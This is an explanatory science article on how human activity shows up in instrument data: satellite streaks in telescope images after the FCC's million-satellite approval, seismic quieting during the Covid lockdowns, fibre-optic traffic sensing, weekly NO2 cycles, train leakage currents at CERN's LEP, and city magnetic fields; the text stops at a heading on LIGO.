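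On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million more as orbiting data centres. Smith (2026) lists the licence's deadlines in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It may use six combinations of height and orbital tilt, and must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and retired. Newsweek notes that the authorisation leaves open whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. The FCC also put off a decision on part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The FCC set no limits to protect astronomy, which it ruled was outside its jurisdiction.

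### What the forecasts assume

Rubin Observatory cites a simulation in which 40,000 satellites leave at least one streak in about 10% of its images and in most images taken during twilight. Kandula and colleagues expect more streaks, at least one in an average exposure. They consider a future with perhaps 100,000 satellites by about 2030, and they also count faint debris, which outnumbers the bright objects.

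*Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy* (2025), by Borlaff's team, forecasts how often satellite streaks would appear in space telescopes' images. If companies completed every constellation proposed at the time, about 560,000 satellites, streaks would appear in 39.6% of Hubble's images and more than 96% of those from SPHEREx and two planned telescopes, China's Xuntian and Europe's ARRAKIHS. After the data-centre proposals, the team repeated the calculation with 1.84 million objects. Hubble's share rose to about 85%, and SPHEREx's images would contain an average of 189 streaks each. Many of the newly proposed satellites would fly much higher than today's, where they are more likely to appear in SPHEREx's images.

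Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, simulated a year of Rubin's survey with SpaceX's million data centres in orbit. About half the satellites followed the line between day and night, which would keep their solar panels in almost constant sunlight. The team modelled each satellite as an enlarged Starlink with enough solar panels to generate 400 kilowatts. Sunlit satellites crossed about 20% of images over the year, and over 80% on the worst nights.

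A million satellites would affect only twice as many images as 40,000, because satellites are lit only in part of the sky and for part of the night. Once there are enough satellites, an image taken in that part of the sky at that time will almost certainly contain a streak, and adding more satellites mainly increases the number of streaks in it. When Jangid and colleagues cut the constellation to a tenth of its size, the share of images that lost any pixels hardly changed, at just under 18%, but the average loss in twilight images fell from 6.9% of pixels to 2.3%. With the full constellation, a typical twilight image contained about 100 streaks.

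The streaks may be wider than in the simulation, which calculated focus blur from the size of the mirror alone. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across. By the workshop's formula, a 70-metre satellite at 700 km would leave a streak about 21 arcseconds wide, compared with roughly 2.5 in the simulation. The same light spread over a wider band would be less likely to overload the detector.

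A streak bright enough to overload Rubin's camera also produces ghost streaks in neighbouring parts of it, because the electronics are so tightly packed. Hainaut calculated the losses from a million satellites at three levels of brightness, adjusted to a standard distance of 550 km. With the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon and the telescope pointing straight up, Rubin would lose about 1% of each image to satellites of magnitude 7 and 39% to satellites of magnitude 6. At magnitude 5, a single streak would ruin an entire image. Jangid and colleagues found that 84% of the streaks in their simulation were brighter than magnitude 7, but they assumed that most bright streaks would spoil only a band up to 100 arcseconds wide. The amount of usable data therefore depends heavily on how far the ghosts spread and how dark SpaceX can make its satellites.

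### What a streak reveals

The direction of a streak reflects the satellite's orbit. In the SPHEREx images, streaks were most common at about 55 degrees to the east–west line, and they formed an X across the sky. This matches the average tilt of satellite orbits, about 53 degrees to the equator. A satellite with that tilt passes over every latitude up to 53 degrees north and south, where the great majority of people live. The angles alone would show only that many objects share similar orbits, but someone who already knew that companies sell internet access from orbit could guess why.

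The width of a satellite's trail gives a rough distance, since nearer satellites are more blurred, although a large satellite far away can look like a small one nearby. Speed and direction are harder to recover, because a satellite that crosses the entire field in one exposure leaves the same line whether it took two seconds or ten, and whichever end it entered from.

Satellite launches also leave a pattern in telescope images. SpaceX releases Starlink satellites in batches, and they may spend weeks or months in a low orbit before climbing to their final height. Soon after launch they travel in a line, called a train, and in 2019 a camera in Chile photographed one as a set of nearly parallel streaks. Images collected over years also reflect the growth of the whole satellite industry. For example, the fraction of Hubble images affected by satellites rose as more were launched.

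Dead satellites and broken rocket parts often tumble, and they flash each time a flat surface reflects sunlight toward the telescope. This can leave a row of dots in the image instead of a continuous line. If an object moves half a degree a second and its dots are a tenth of a degree apart, it flashes five times a second. It may spin more slowly than that, because an object with several shiny faces flashes several times per turn.

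### Glints that look like stars

A single flash is more troublesome because it can look like a star that appeared and vanished. It needn't be very bright. Kandula and colleagues calculate that a half-second glint of magnitude 16, averaged over Rubin's 30-second exposure, would register at magnitude 20.5, far above the detection limit. But the flash must be short enough that the object hardly moves, which in low orbit means about a thousandth of a second. Satellites some 36,000 km up move so slowly against the stars that a flash of a tenth of a second can still look like a point. Rubin sends astronomers automatic alerts about new objects and withholds those that coincide with a known satellite, but this doesn't help with uncatalogued debris.

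The best-known case involved GN-z11, then the most distant galaxy known. In April 2017, while the Keck telescope in Hawaii was observing it, a bright source appeared in one exposure and was gone in the next. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A possible bright ultraviolet flash from a galaxy at redshift z ≈ 11* that the light came from a gamma-ray burst, the explosion of a massive star, when the universe was about 400 million years old. They had checked for known satellites and thought a chance crossing very unlikely.

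Such a crossing was hard to recognise because the instrument was a spectrograph, which lets in light through a narrow slit and spreads it out by colour. A moving object's light reaches the detector only for the instant the object crosses the slit, so it looks like a flash from a fixed point rather than a streak.

In their reply, *GN-z11-flash from a man-made satellite not a gamma-ray burst at redshift 11*, Michałowski, Kamiński and colleagues (2021) used public orbital data to attribute the light to a discarded Breeze-M, the upper stage of a Russian Proton rocket. This explanation is much more likely than a gamma-ray burst, since debris crosses the sky every night and nobody had ever seen a burst at that distance. But nothing in the spectrum itself pointed to a rocket, so they needed a catalogue of objects in orbit to identify it.

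### Flashes from before the first satellite

Satellites cannot have caused star-like dots on photographs taken before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The Palomar Observatory in California began photographing the northern sky on glass plates in 1949. Researchers led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel have catalogued more than 100,000 dots that each appear on one plate but not in other images of the same part of the sky.

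*Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey (POSS-I) may be associated with nuclear testing* (Bruehl and Villarroel, 2025) compared the dates of these dots with the dates of above-ground nuclear tests. Dots were 45% more likely within a day of a test, and the probability of chance alone producing an association this strong was 0.008. The number of dots also rose slightly with the number of reported UFO sightings.

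In a companion paper, *Aligned, Multiple-transient Events in the First Palomar Sky Survey* (2025), Villarroel and colleagues suggested that some dots might be glints from reflective objects high above the Earth. If so, fewer should appear in the Earth's shadow, where nothing can reflect sunlight, and they did find fewer. The shortage was 22 standard deviations when they compared the dots with the whole northern sky, but only 7.6 when they allowed for where the telescope had pointed. The result is therefore sensitive to the pattern of observations, and any remaining error in that correction could reduce the shortage further.

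Critics think many of the dots are flaws in the plates. In *On the nature of apparent transient sources on the National Geographic Society–Palomar Observatory Sky Survey glass copy plates*, Hambly and Blair (2024) studied the shapes of some dots that Villarroel's team had reported. They concluded that these were probably defects in the light-sensitive coating, and suggested that the defects arose when technicians copied the original plates for distribution.

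Nuclear tests would not cause copying flaws, but the timing of the observations might still produce the correlation. Bruehl and Villarroel's comparison covers all 2,718 days from November 1949 to April 1957, including days when the telescope took no photographs and no dots could appear. Palomar needed clear, moonless nights, and the United States tested bombs in Nevada in series that lasted weeks or months. If the telescope took more photographs than usual during those series, dots would be more common near tests even if every dot were a flaw. A fairer comparison would use only nights with plates and count the dots on each plate.

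Fallout could also create a real connection without anything in the sky, because it can mark photographic material. Radioactive particles from the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, contaminated packaging used by Kodak and spotted its X-ray film. Fallout marks on the Palomar plates would be a human trace, though not one left by objects in orbit. Examining the original plates under a microscope might help to distinguish such damage from the image of a real flash.

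## What do seismometers record of daily life, and what did the lockdowns show?

A seismometer near a town records the vibrations people make as they walk, drive and work, day and night. Seismologists call these vibrations cultural noise, or anthropogenic seismic noise. Like radio interference and satellite streaks, they are an added signal. They normally never stop, so it was hard to say how much of the background vibration came from people until 2020, when most governments ordered their populations to stay at home in response to Covid-19.

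### How traffic shakes the ground

A moving vehicle presses on the road with a force that varies from moment to moment, and each variation sends waves into the ground. Each turn of an unbalanced machine and each footstep also sends out waves. Much of the energy travels along the surface as Rayleigh waves. The Seismological Society of America lists other sources, including factories, mines, lawn mowers and the shaking of buildings as people move around inside them.

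Human and natural vibrations mostly occupy different frequencies. Ocean waves press on the seabed and cause a slow tremor, which is the strongest signal at quiet stations all over the world. Above 1 Hz (one cycle a second), human activity usually dominates. Díaz, Ruiz and colleagues (2017), in *Urban Seismology*, worked out what caused the vibrations at a single seismometer in the basement of their institute in Barcelona:

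| Source | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Ocean waves | 0.04–1 Hz, clearest at 0.1–0.25 Hz |
| Crowd celebrating a goal | mostly 1–6 Hz |
| Crowd dancing | 1.8–2.5 Hz, and multiples of that |
| Road traffic | above 1 Hz, strongest at 8–35 Hz |
| Underground trains | 20–40 Hz, and 0.008–0.05 Hz |
| Fireworks | mostly above 20 Hz |

The 1 Hz boundary is approximate. Wind shakes buildings at frequencies on both sides of it, and the trains also produce a signal far below it. That signal may be magnetic interference rather than vibration. Díaz and colleagues think that electric current leaking from the railway changes the magnetic field around the seismometer, which disturbs its mechanism.

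Vibrations fade with distance for two reasons. The energy spreads out along a widening circle, and the ground absorbs a fraction of it in every cycle. For a Rayleigh wave of frequency f and speed v, the amplitude A at distance R from the source is roughly

A(R) = A₀ √(R₀/R) e^(−πf(R − R₀)/(Qv))

where A₀ is the amplitude at some nearer distance R₀, and Q is a number that is higher for rock that absorbs less. *Decrease in seismic noise after COVID19 lockdown outside Washington DC*, a poster about one station in Virginia, used this kind of model with a speed of 2.5 km/s and a Q of 20. It traced the station's noise to trucks on a nearby highway. With the same values, a 10 Hz vibration that travels from 100 metres to 5 kilometres away shrinks to about 1/150 of its size, while a 1 Hz vibration shrinks only to about a tenth. High-frequency noise is therefore mostly local, and slow tremors from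 the ocean can reach the middle of a continent.

Depth has a similar effect. The motion of a Rayleigh wave largely dies out within about one wavelength of the surface, which at 2.5 km/s is 250 metres for a 10 Hz wave and 2.5 kilometres for a 1 Hz wave. But traffic also produces body waves, which travel down through the rock. *Characterization of the seismic field at Virgo and improved estimates of Newtonian-noise* (2021) found both kinds of wave at 10 Hz at Virgo, a gravitational-wave detector in Italy. Both came from the direction of a highway bridge and were stronger by day.

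Burying a seismometer doesn't shield it from human noise if people are working underground nearby. *Long term measurements from the Mátra Gravitational and Geophysical Laboratory* (2018) compared two sensors in a Hungarian mine, at depths of 88 and 404 metres. People were still working shifts in the mine, and the noise varied between day and night and fell at weekends.

### Why a weekly rhythm points to people

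Virgo's seismometers record the Italian working day. *The Virgo O3 run and the impact of the environment* (2022) reports that noise between 1 and 5 Hz was high from 8:00 to 17:00, dipped slightly at lunchtime, between 12:00 and 14:00, and was lowest at weekends and on holidays. The noise dropped sharply on Christmas Day 2019 and New Year's Day 2020, both Wednesdays.

A day–night difference alone is weak evidence of human activity, because the Sun also produces one by heating the air and ground, which gives wind and temperature a 24-hour cycle. In *Seismic monitoring of the Auckland Volcanic Field during New Zealand's COVID-19 lockdown*, van Wijk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021) suspect that ocean swell also contributes to the daily variation at their stations.

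The seven-day week is a human convention, and no natural process is known to stay in step with it for decades, so a lasting difference between Sundays and Mondays almost certainly comes from people. *Diurnal variation in the effect of the weekend in global seismic activity* applies this reasoning to lists of earthquakes. The world's earthquakes appear to be most frequent around local midnight and least frequent around noon, but the difference is almost three times smaller on Saturdays and Sundays. A natural cause, such as the Sun's daily effect on the Earth's magnetic field, should be just as strong at weekends.

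Holidays whose dates change from year to year leave an even more distinctive trace. The Lunar New Year's date varies by up to a month, and *COVID-19 societal response captured by seismic noise in China and Italy* (2020) tracks the holiday's effect in 20 years of seismic noise from the city of Enshi, in China's Hubei province.

When people are busy, their noise hides the smallest earthquakes, and seismic networks miss them. Atef, Liu and Gao, in *Apparent Weekly and Daily Earthquake Periodicities in the Western United States*, found that from 1963 to 2008 the region's network recorded about 5% more earthquakes on Sundays than on weekdays, and 9% more in the early morning than in the middle of the day. They concluded that the earthquakes themselves were no more frequent at those times.

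For example, at a station on Mount Vesuvius, each passing tourist bus disturbs the recording for about seven minutes, and 30 to 35 pass in a day, according to *Cultural noise and the night-day asymmetry of the seismic activity* (2018). That can take up 245 of the 720 minutes of daytime, so in the tourist season the station would be expected to miss about 35% of very small earthquakes. A list of the recorded earthquakes' times and magnitudes would still reflect the bus timetable through its gaps, even with all of the buses' vibration removed.

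### The quiet of 2020

The largest seismic study of the lockdowns is *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*, by Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues (2020). They gathered recordings from 337 seismometers, some belonging to national networks and others to volunteers with inexpensive instruments at home or in schools, and 268 had usable data. Brogan reports that these 268 stations were in 117 countries in *COVID-19 lockdown causes 50% global reduction in human-linked Earth vibrations*, a press release from Imperial College London.

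Lecocq and colleagues looked at vertical motion between 4 and 14 Hz, well above the frequencies of ocean noise. Seismologists usually measure noise by splitting each recording into short stretches, calculating the power at each frequency, adding up the power within the chosen band and taking the square root. The result is a typical size for the ground's motion. Lecocq's team took the median for each day and expressed it as a percentage change from the period before the local lockdown.

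Noise fell noticeably at 185 of the 268 stations. The quiet began in China in late January, reached Italy next, and spread to the rest of Europe and the world in March and April. It lasted longer than the usual lull between Christmas and New Year and was often deeper. The global median noise level fell by as much as 50%. Brogan describes this as an average fall of 50% from March to May, but in the paper 50% is the largest fall.

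The paper's global median drop covers only the 185 stations where noise fell. Including the other 83 would make the drop smaller.

A 50% fall in amplitude is about 6 decibels and leaves a quarter of the original power. The powers of unrelated vibrations add, so if natural noise at a station stayed the same, people had been producing at least three quarters of the power in that band. The true share was probably higher, since some freight, factory work and supermarket trips continued during the lockdowns.

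Such an estimate is possible because the lockdowns were a natural experiment. A seismometer in a city usually records more noise than one in a desert, but the two may also stand on different rock, near different buildings and at different distances from the sea. In 2020 people's behaviour changed while the rock and the instrument stayed the same. The season and weather also changed, but they can hardly explain why noise fell at different times in different places. In Heilongjiang, in north-east China, noise fell only in April, months after it fell in Hubei.

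The effect extended well beyond city streets:

- In Auckland, noise halved at a seismometer 380 metres beneath the city, and at another 98 metres beneath an uninhabited island 14 kilometres from the centre.
- In Rundu, a Namibian town with about an eighth of the population density of Brussels, it fell by more than 25%.
- At the Black Forest Observatory in Germany, a reference station in bedrock 150 to 170 metres below the surface, lockdown nights were slightly quieter than any since at least Christmas 2015.

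Lecocq and colleagues compared the noise with mobile phone movement data compiled by Google and others. Worldwide, the correlation was above 0.9 for many categories of activity, where 1 is a perfect match. Time spent at home rose as the noise fell. These correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear, because any two quantities that dropped steeply in March 2020 and recovered gradually, as these did, would correlate strongly.

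In Barbados, seismic noise began to fall one or two weeks before the curfew, and flight records suggest that this was partly because tourists were going home. In Brussels, seismic noise fell by 33%, but a microphone beside a major road recorded a larger fall in sound, so the seismometer must have been picking up more than nearby traffic. Some schools and universities were 20% quieter during lockdown than during ordinary school holidays, apparently because the streets around them were quiet as well.

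The lockdowns also let seismologists test whether human noise hides earthquakes. A magnitude 5.0 earthquake in Mexico was visible in the unfiltered recording from a volunteer's instrument in the city of Querétaro, 380 kilometres away, where noise had fallen by about 40%. Normally, seismologists would have had to filter out the city's noise to see it. In Auckland, van Wijk and colleagues searched for small earthquakes by comparing the recordings with the waveforms of known ones. They found 35 in a period for which the official list had five, but no more during lockdown than at other times. Their method matches the shape of a signal and depends less on its size. How much human activity affects an earthquake list therefore depends partly on how seismologists compile it.

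### Where the pattern fails

Lecocq and colleagues had no stations in many places, and they weighted each station equally, regardless of how many people lived nearby. Their global figure therefore summarizes noise at the places with seismometers, and doesn't measure the activity of the average person or the noise in the average square kilometre.

Results can differ greatly even within one city. Noise fell at only six of the ten stations that monitor Auckland's volcanoes. Two of the others are on exposed parts of the coast, where wind and ocean swell masked any human signal. Another, in a deep borehole on a peninsula, was always quiet. The tenth is near a motorway that carried essential goods throughout the lockdown, and farming may have added to its noise.

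The size of the measured drop also depends on the choice of frequencies. At the island borehole where Lecocq and colleagues found that noise had halved, van Wijk and colleagues found only a small reduction and no difference between weekdays and weekends. Their frequency range, 0.1 to 50 Hz, included noise from the ocean.

At the station in Virginia, the seismic noise didn't closely match Apple's index of requests for directions, which fell by half in March 2020 and had recovered by early June. The mismatch is not very surprising, because the main source of the noise was probably trucks on one highway, and truck drivers on a regular route have little reason to look up directions.

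### Curfews and the recovery

France is a better test of how closely the noise follows human activity, because its pandemic rules changed many times. In *Societal Impact of COVID-19 Crisis on the Ambient Seismic Noise*, Mattern, Bardavid and colleagues (2025) used 127 French stations and a slightly narrower band, 4 to 8 Hz. They compared each half-hour with the same time on the corresponding day in 2019, which removed the effect of ordinary weekends and holidays.

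During the first lockdown, 109 of the stations were quieter. The median fall in noise was 15.3% overall, 24.4% at urban stations and 12.2% at rural ones. The overall median is much lower than the 50% in the global study, partly because it includes stations with no reduction and covers the whole lockdown instead of its quietest point. Noise rose at a few stations, some of them near a dam or a mountain stream, where changes in water flow could have outweighed any change in human activity.

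The second lockdown, in autumn 2020, left schools open and allowed many people to go to work. Noise hardly changed during the day but fell by 10–15% at night. In 2021 the government imposed a curfew that started at 18:00, then moved it to 19:00, 21:00 and 23:00. The quieter part of the evening broadly followed these changes, though the 23:00 curfew had no clear effect. Traffic counters within 15 kilometres of the stations showed a similar pattern. This is stronger evidence than the worldwide correlation with phone data, because an unrelated cause would have had to change on the same dates and at the same times of day as the curfew.

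From mid-January to the end of February 2021, however, nights were 10–15% noisier than in 2019, even though the whole country was under curfew. Mattern and colleagues don't identify the cause. Winter storms may have added noise, or the same weeks of 2019 may have been unusually quiet.

After the first lockdown ended on 11 May 2020, noise in France stayed low for about four weeks. By the month before the second lockdown, it was above its 2019 level. Noise in Beijing took longer to return to normal, and had still not done so when Lecocq and colleagues finished their analysis.

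Mattern and colleagues later extended their comparison to the end of 2023. Noise was generally below the 2019 level in 2022 and above it in 2023, but evenings and nights remained about 10% quieter throughout. The traffic counters showed the same thing, so people in France may still have been travelling less in the evening than before the pandemic. The comparison becomes less reliable over time because it depends on a single reference year. For example, noise around November and December of 2021 and 2022 was about 20% lower than in 2019, especially in the countryside, but those periods were also much warmer, which suggests that at least some of the difference was natural.

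### What a single seismometer can pick out

A full seismic recording contains much more than the overall noise level. From early morning until late evening, the seismometer in Barcelona recorded traffic noise that rose and fell every two minutes. Díaz and colleagues first suspected a nearby machine, such as a refrigerator or an air conditioner. They then timed the traffic lights on Avinguda Diagonal, a wide avenue 150 metres away, and found the same two-minute cycle, with a green light for 90 seconds on the avenue and 30 seconds on the side street.

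The same record shows a morning rush hour but no clear evening one, more activity on Friday and Saturday nights, and a small rise on Sunday afternoons as people drove home from a weekend away. It also shows individual underground trains, which passed about every four minutes during working hours and every eight at night, and ran later on Fridays and all night on Saturdays, as in the published timetable.

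On 14 May 2016 Bruce Springsteen played to as many as 65,000 people in FC Barcelona's stadium, 500 metres from the seismometer. A crowd jumping in time to music sends regular pulses into the ground, and their spectrum has evenly spaced peaks, the lowest at the rate of the jumping. "Dancing in the Dark" has 149 beats a minute on record, or 2.5 a second, and it produced a peak at 2.4 Hz. "Tenth Avenue Freeze-Out", at 117 beats a minute, produced one at 1.9 Hz. The peaks don't match the recorded tempos exactly, perhaps because the band played at slightly different speeds. Songs would also be hard to identify this way, because "Purple Rain", "Bobby Jean" and "Twist and Shout" all produced a peak at 2.1 Hz.

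Football crowds leave a different pattern. When Barcelona scored three late goals against Bayern Munich in May 2015, each celebration lasted 17 or 18 seconds. Its energy was spread fairly evenly across the frequency band because people jumped up without a shared rhythm. Fireworks at the stadium produced much higher frequencies, probably because their sound travelled through the air and then shook the ground.

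The signals differ enough to distinguish a concert from a match, but someone who didn't know about the stadium could easily misread them, because restless volcanoes and colliding icebergs also produce evenly spaced peaks. In 2006, scientists with temporary seismometers in Cameroon were surprised by tremors that appeared all over the country at once. They eventually realised that people were celebrating while watching the national football team on television, much as Spanish supporters did 20 years later.

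### Telephone cables as seismometers

Distributed acoustic sensing turns an ordinary fibre-optic cable into a line of thousands of vibration sensors. A device at one end sends pulses of laser light down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of it back. The delay before the light returns shows where along the cable it was scattered. If a passing car stretches the fibre slightly at that point, the returning light wave shifts, and the size of the shift shows how much the fibre stretched.

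In *Monitoring Urban Traffic Dynamics at High Spatiotemporal Resolution Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected such a device to 23 kilometres of telecommunications cable around Texas A&M University. It took a reading every 4 metres, 100 times a second, throughout October and November 2023. On a chart of position against time, a moving vehicle appears as a line whose slope gives its speed. The team trained an image-recognition model to find these lines, using 4,000 artificial examples and 900 real ones labelled by a person. The model's vehicle counts correlated with manual counts at 0.93. It did less well in heavy traffic, where the lines overlap.

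The team measured congestion by dividing the number of vehicles by their average speed. On 28 October, when the university's football team played at home, congestion was 34.2% higher over the day than on ordinary Saturdays. It was already 30–40% higher before 05:00, probably because of the Midnight Yell Practice, a rally that students traditionally hold the night before a game. It peaked again at about 06:00 to 07:00 and at 10:00, before the 11:00 kick-off, and was nearly double its normal level at around 20:00. Congestion fell by 49.9% over Thanksgiving, and the morning rush almost disappeared on the main roads.

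The cable provides only the number, speeds and positions of vehicles. Tian and colleagues attribute the evening peak to celebrations because they know the home team won. A losing team's supporters might also have stayed out late, and researchers could not tell celebration from disappointment using the vibrations alone.

Cohen and Lellouch (2026) point out in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* that fibre sensing can be sensitive enough to detect footsteps, and even rats in a cable duct. They modelled a city's streets as a network and asked what someone could learn by monitoring a given share of them. Monitoring less than 10% of the streets would be enough to follow the general level of activity. At about 52%, the monitored streets join into a single network covering the city, which would allow citywide traffic statistics. Following individual vehicles or pedestrians would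 require monitoring nearly every street, so they consider the risk to privacy very low.

Their model is based on small, cheap sensors that are still in development, and the reassurance applies mainly to following someone across a whole city. Tian and colleagues could already detect single vehicles on the roads beside their cable. On a quiet street with only a few houses, the time a car leaves each morning might be enough to work out whose it is, even though the cable recorded no faces or number plates.

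## Which other instruments register the working week, trains and power plants?

The working week appears in satellite measurements of air pollution and in the magnetic fields of cities, as well as in seismometer records. Electric trains once shifted the energy of a particle accelerator near Geneva, and freight trains disturb a gravitational-wave detector in Louisiana. A neutrino detector under a mountain recorded the shutdown of Japan's nuclear reactors. These traces enter the data through different physical processes, and some reveal much more about people than others.

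### Days of rest in satellite maps

Engines, furnaces and power plants give off nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a gas that absorbs some wavelengths of sunlight more strongly than others. A satellite can measure it by splitting sunlight reflected from the Earth into wavelengths and checking how much is missing at each. Most NO2 near the ground disappears within about a day, so high readings indicate a nearby source, and the level can fall noticeably in a single day of rest.

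Beirle, Platt and colleagues (2003), in *Weekly cycle of NO2 by GOME measurements*, averaged six years of NO2 readings from a European satellite by day of the week. They needed long averages because each reading covered an area of 320 by 40 kilometres, much larger than a city, and the satellite took three days to cover the globe. In the cities they studied in the United States, Europe and Japan, NO2 was lowest on Sunday, typically by 25–50%. In Israel it was lowest on Saturday, the Jewish Sabbath, and in Islamic cities it was slightly lower on Friday.

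Stavrakou, Müller and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities*, using 2005 to 2017 data from a sharper instrument. Of 274 cities, 115 had a lowest day that differed from the weekly average by more than three times the standard error. Only two or three cities would pass that threshold by chance. In 112 of the 115, the lowest day was a traditional day of rest: Sunday in 84 cities, Friday in 20 and Saturday in eight. Mecca's NO2 level on Friday was 25% below its weekly average. Jerusalem's was 23% below on Saturday, with a smaller dip on Friday that the team attributes largely to nearby Muslim-majority cities.

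The pattern follows the official working week more closely than religion. Morocco, Turkey, Lebanon and Pakistan work from Monday to Friday, and NO2 there is lowest on Sunday, although most people in these countries are Muslim. Chinese cities have no significant weekly minimum, even though people there also have weekends off. Beirle and colleagues suggest that most of the NO2 in these cities came from power plants and heavy industry, which run all week.

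The weekly NO2 cycle can also fade while people's habits stay the same. In American cities, Sunday NO2 was 28% below the weekly average in 2005–2007 but only 12% below in 2015–2017. Emissions had fallen steeply in between, so a larger share of the remaining NO2 had drifted in from elsewhere, and that share has no weekly cycle. In Baghdad, where pollution was increasing, the Friday dip deepened.

A satellite's orbit can produce a false weekly pattern. The satellite Beirle's team used repeated its path over the ground every 35 days, a multiple of seven, so its readings lined up differently with a given city on Tuesdays than on Wednesdays. The team thinks this explains an unusually high Tuesday level in Essen, Germany.

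Atmospheric chemists can use the weekly cycle in emissions to estimate how long NO2 stays in the air. Emissions are low on Sunday, so if NO2 lasted a long time, Monday's air would still be cleaner than usual. In Germany, Monday levels were back to normal in summer but not in winter. From this, Beirle and colleagues estimated that NO2 lasts about 6 hours in summer and 18 to 24 hours in winter.

Scientists call the drop in pollution the weekend effect, and they disagree about whether it extends to the weather. It could, because particles from exhaust and industry affect how clouds form. Beirle and colleagues mention an earlier report of a weekly cycle in rainfall, and Stavrakou and colleagues cite reports of one in cloudiness. But Beirle's team found that cloud cover over Germany averaged 45.7% on Sundays and 45.0% on working days, a difference well within the ordinary variation, since individual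 working days ranged from 43.1% to 47.9%. Any real effect of the week on the weather is probably small, and anyone who searches enough places and kinds of weather will find some weekly patterns by chance.

The Covid-19 lockdowns produced a much larger drop in NO2. The Royal Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy's *Sharp changes in NO2 observed by TROPOMI during lockdowns* reports reductions of 20–50% in many large cities. The weather may have caused some of this drop, since it can change a month's NO2 by about 15% from one year to the next. *Disentangling the impact of the COVID-19 lockdowns on urban NO2* reports that the weather in much of the United States especially favoured low NO2 in spring 2020. After adjusting for the weather, the study found that NO2 fell by between 9.2% and 43.4% in 20 North American cities, with a median of 21.6%.

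### French trains in a particle accelerator

The Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) ran in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists used it to measure the mass of the Z boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. To do this, they needed to know the beam energy to within about 1 MeV (a million electronvolts), or 20 parts per million. They could measure it that precisely only a few times a week. Between measurements, they estimated it from the strength of the magnets that bent the beams around the ring.

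In 1995, researchers put probes inside two magnets in the LEP tunnel for the first time. Brun, Dehning and colleagues report in *A newly observed effect affects the LEP beam energy* that the magnetic field fluctuated for most of the day and gradually rose, by the equivalent of 12 MeV over one 14-hour period. A reference magnet on the surface showed almost no fluctuation or rise.

There were two good clues to the cause. The fluctuations stopped every night from about midnight until 4:00 or 4:30, and whenever the field rose at one probe it fell at the other. An electric current could explain these opposite changes if it entered the ring at one point, flowed both ways round and left at another. But nobody knew where such a current would come from, and the team offered a bottle of champagne to anyone who could help. Bravin, Brun and colleagues (1997) report in *The Influence of Train Leakage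 Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* that a Mr Fleury of the Geneva utility company won it by suggesting trains.

An electric locomotive takes current from an overhead line and returns it through the rails. Because the rails are imperfectly insulated, up to a quarter of the returning current can leak into the ground, where it tends to follow metal. Near Geneva, it flowed through CERN's older accelerators and into the metal pipe that contained LEP's beams. It left the tunnel near the river Versoix, probably because the ground there conducts well, and returned to the railway. The current in the pipe disturbed the field of the magnets around it.

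The main source of the leaked current was the French line from Geneva towards Lyon, which uses direct current at 1,500 volts. The Swiss line uses alternating current at 15,000 volts. At that voltage, a train of the same power draws only a tenth as much current, and alternating current stays close to the line when it leaks.

On 13 November 1995 the team recorded the voltage on the rails at a local station, the voltage on the beam pipe and the magnetic field in the tunnel. All three jumped together when the 16:50 high-speed train left for Paris, which confirmed the link to the trains. This also explained the nightly calm, because the leakage current almost vanished during those hours.

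Trains could cause a lasting rise in the magnetic field as well as brief jumps, because the magnets retained part of the change after each surge of current. A second surge of the same size had no further effect, but a larger one raised the field again. The team later reproduced the recorded current in a spare piece of beam pipe inside a test magnet, and the field changed in much the same way as it had in the tunnel.

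Trains were one of several influences on the beams. Changes in temperature caused drifts of a similar size, and the Moon's tides, the level of Lake Geneva and rainfall all slightly deformed the ring. A precise prediction of the beam energy had to account for all of these.

### The magnetic fields of two cities

Magnetometers pick up electric railways more directly. For *Network of sensitive magnetometers for urban studies* (2017), Bowen, Zhivun and colleagues installed four magnetometers in Berkeley, California, between 130 metres and 2 kilometres from the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) tracks, and used three for their comparisons. The trains dominated the readings, and the fluctuations were weaker further from the line.

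On Sunday 20 March 2016, the field was quiet from 1:26 to 7:55, while no trains were running. For the rest of the day it followed a pattern that repeated every 20 minutes, as often as trains were scheduled on the nearest line. On the previous Wednesday, the quiet period was much shorter and the field showed no strong 20-minute pattern, because trains ran more often and on an additional route.

Once researchers know the usual pattern, they can also look for departures from it. Bowen and colleagues averaged 46 repetitions to find the typical shape of the signal. At noon, one station recorded a disturbance that the others did not, so the source was probably nearby. Another affected all three stations, which suggests a change in how the trains were running.

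Dumont, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Do cities have a unique magnetic pulse?*, compared four weeks of magnetic field data from Berkeley with four from Brooklyn. The Earth's field in Berkeley, about 50 microteslas, typically fluctuated by about 0.1 microteslas during the day and a tenth of that at night. In Brooklyn the fluctuations stayed above 0.3 microteslas even at night. Brooklyn also had a regular weekday pattern that disappeared at weekends and on the Memorial Day holiday, while in Berkeley weekdays and weekends looked similar.

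This is weak evidence that each city has its own magnetic signature, because most of the comparison relies on one sensor in each. The Berkeley sensor was in a residential area 90 metres from the BART line. The Brooklyn sensor was on the twelfth floor of an office building above an underground station, so the quiet weekends may partly reflect idle lifts and unlit offices in that building. The office can't have been the only source, since the fluctuations began to decrease at about 23:00, hours after most people had gone home. But when the team took portable sensors around Brooklyn, readings taken a few metres apart matched closely, and the match quickly disappeared at greater distances. Researchers would need many more sensors to separate a city's magnetic pattern from that of a single building.

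### Trains, trucks and footsteps at LIGO

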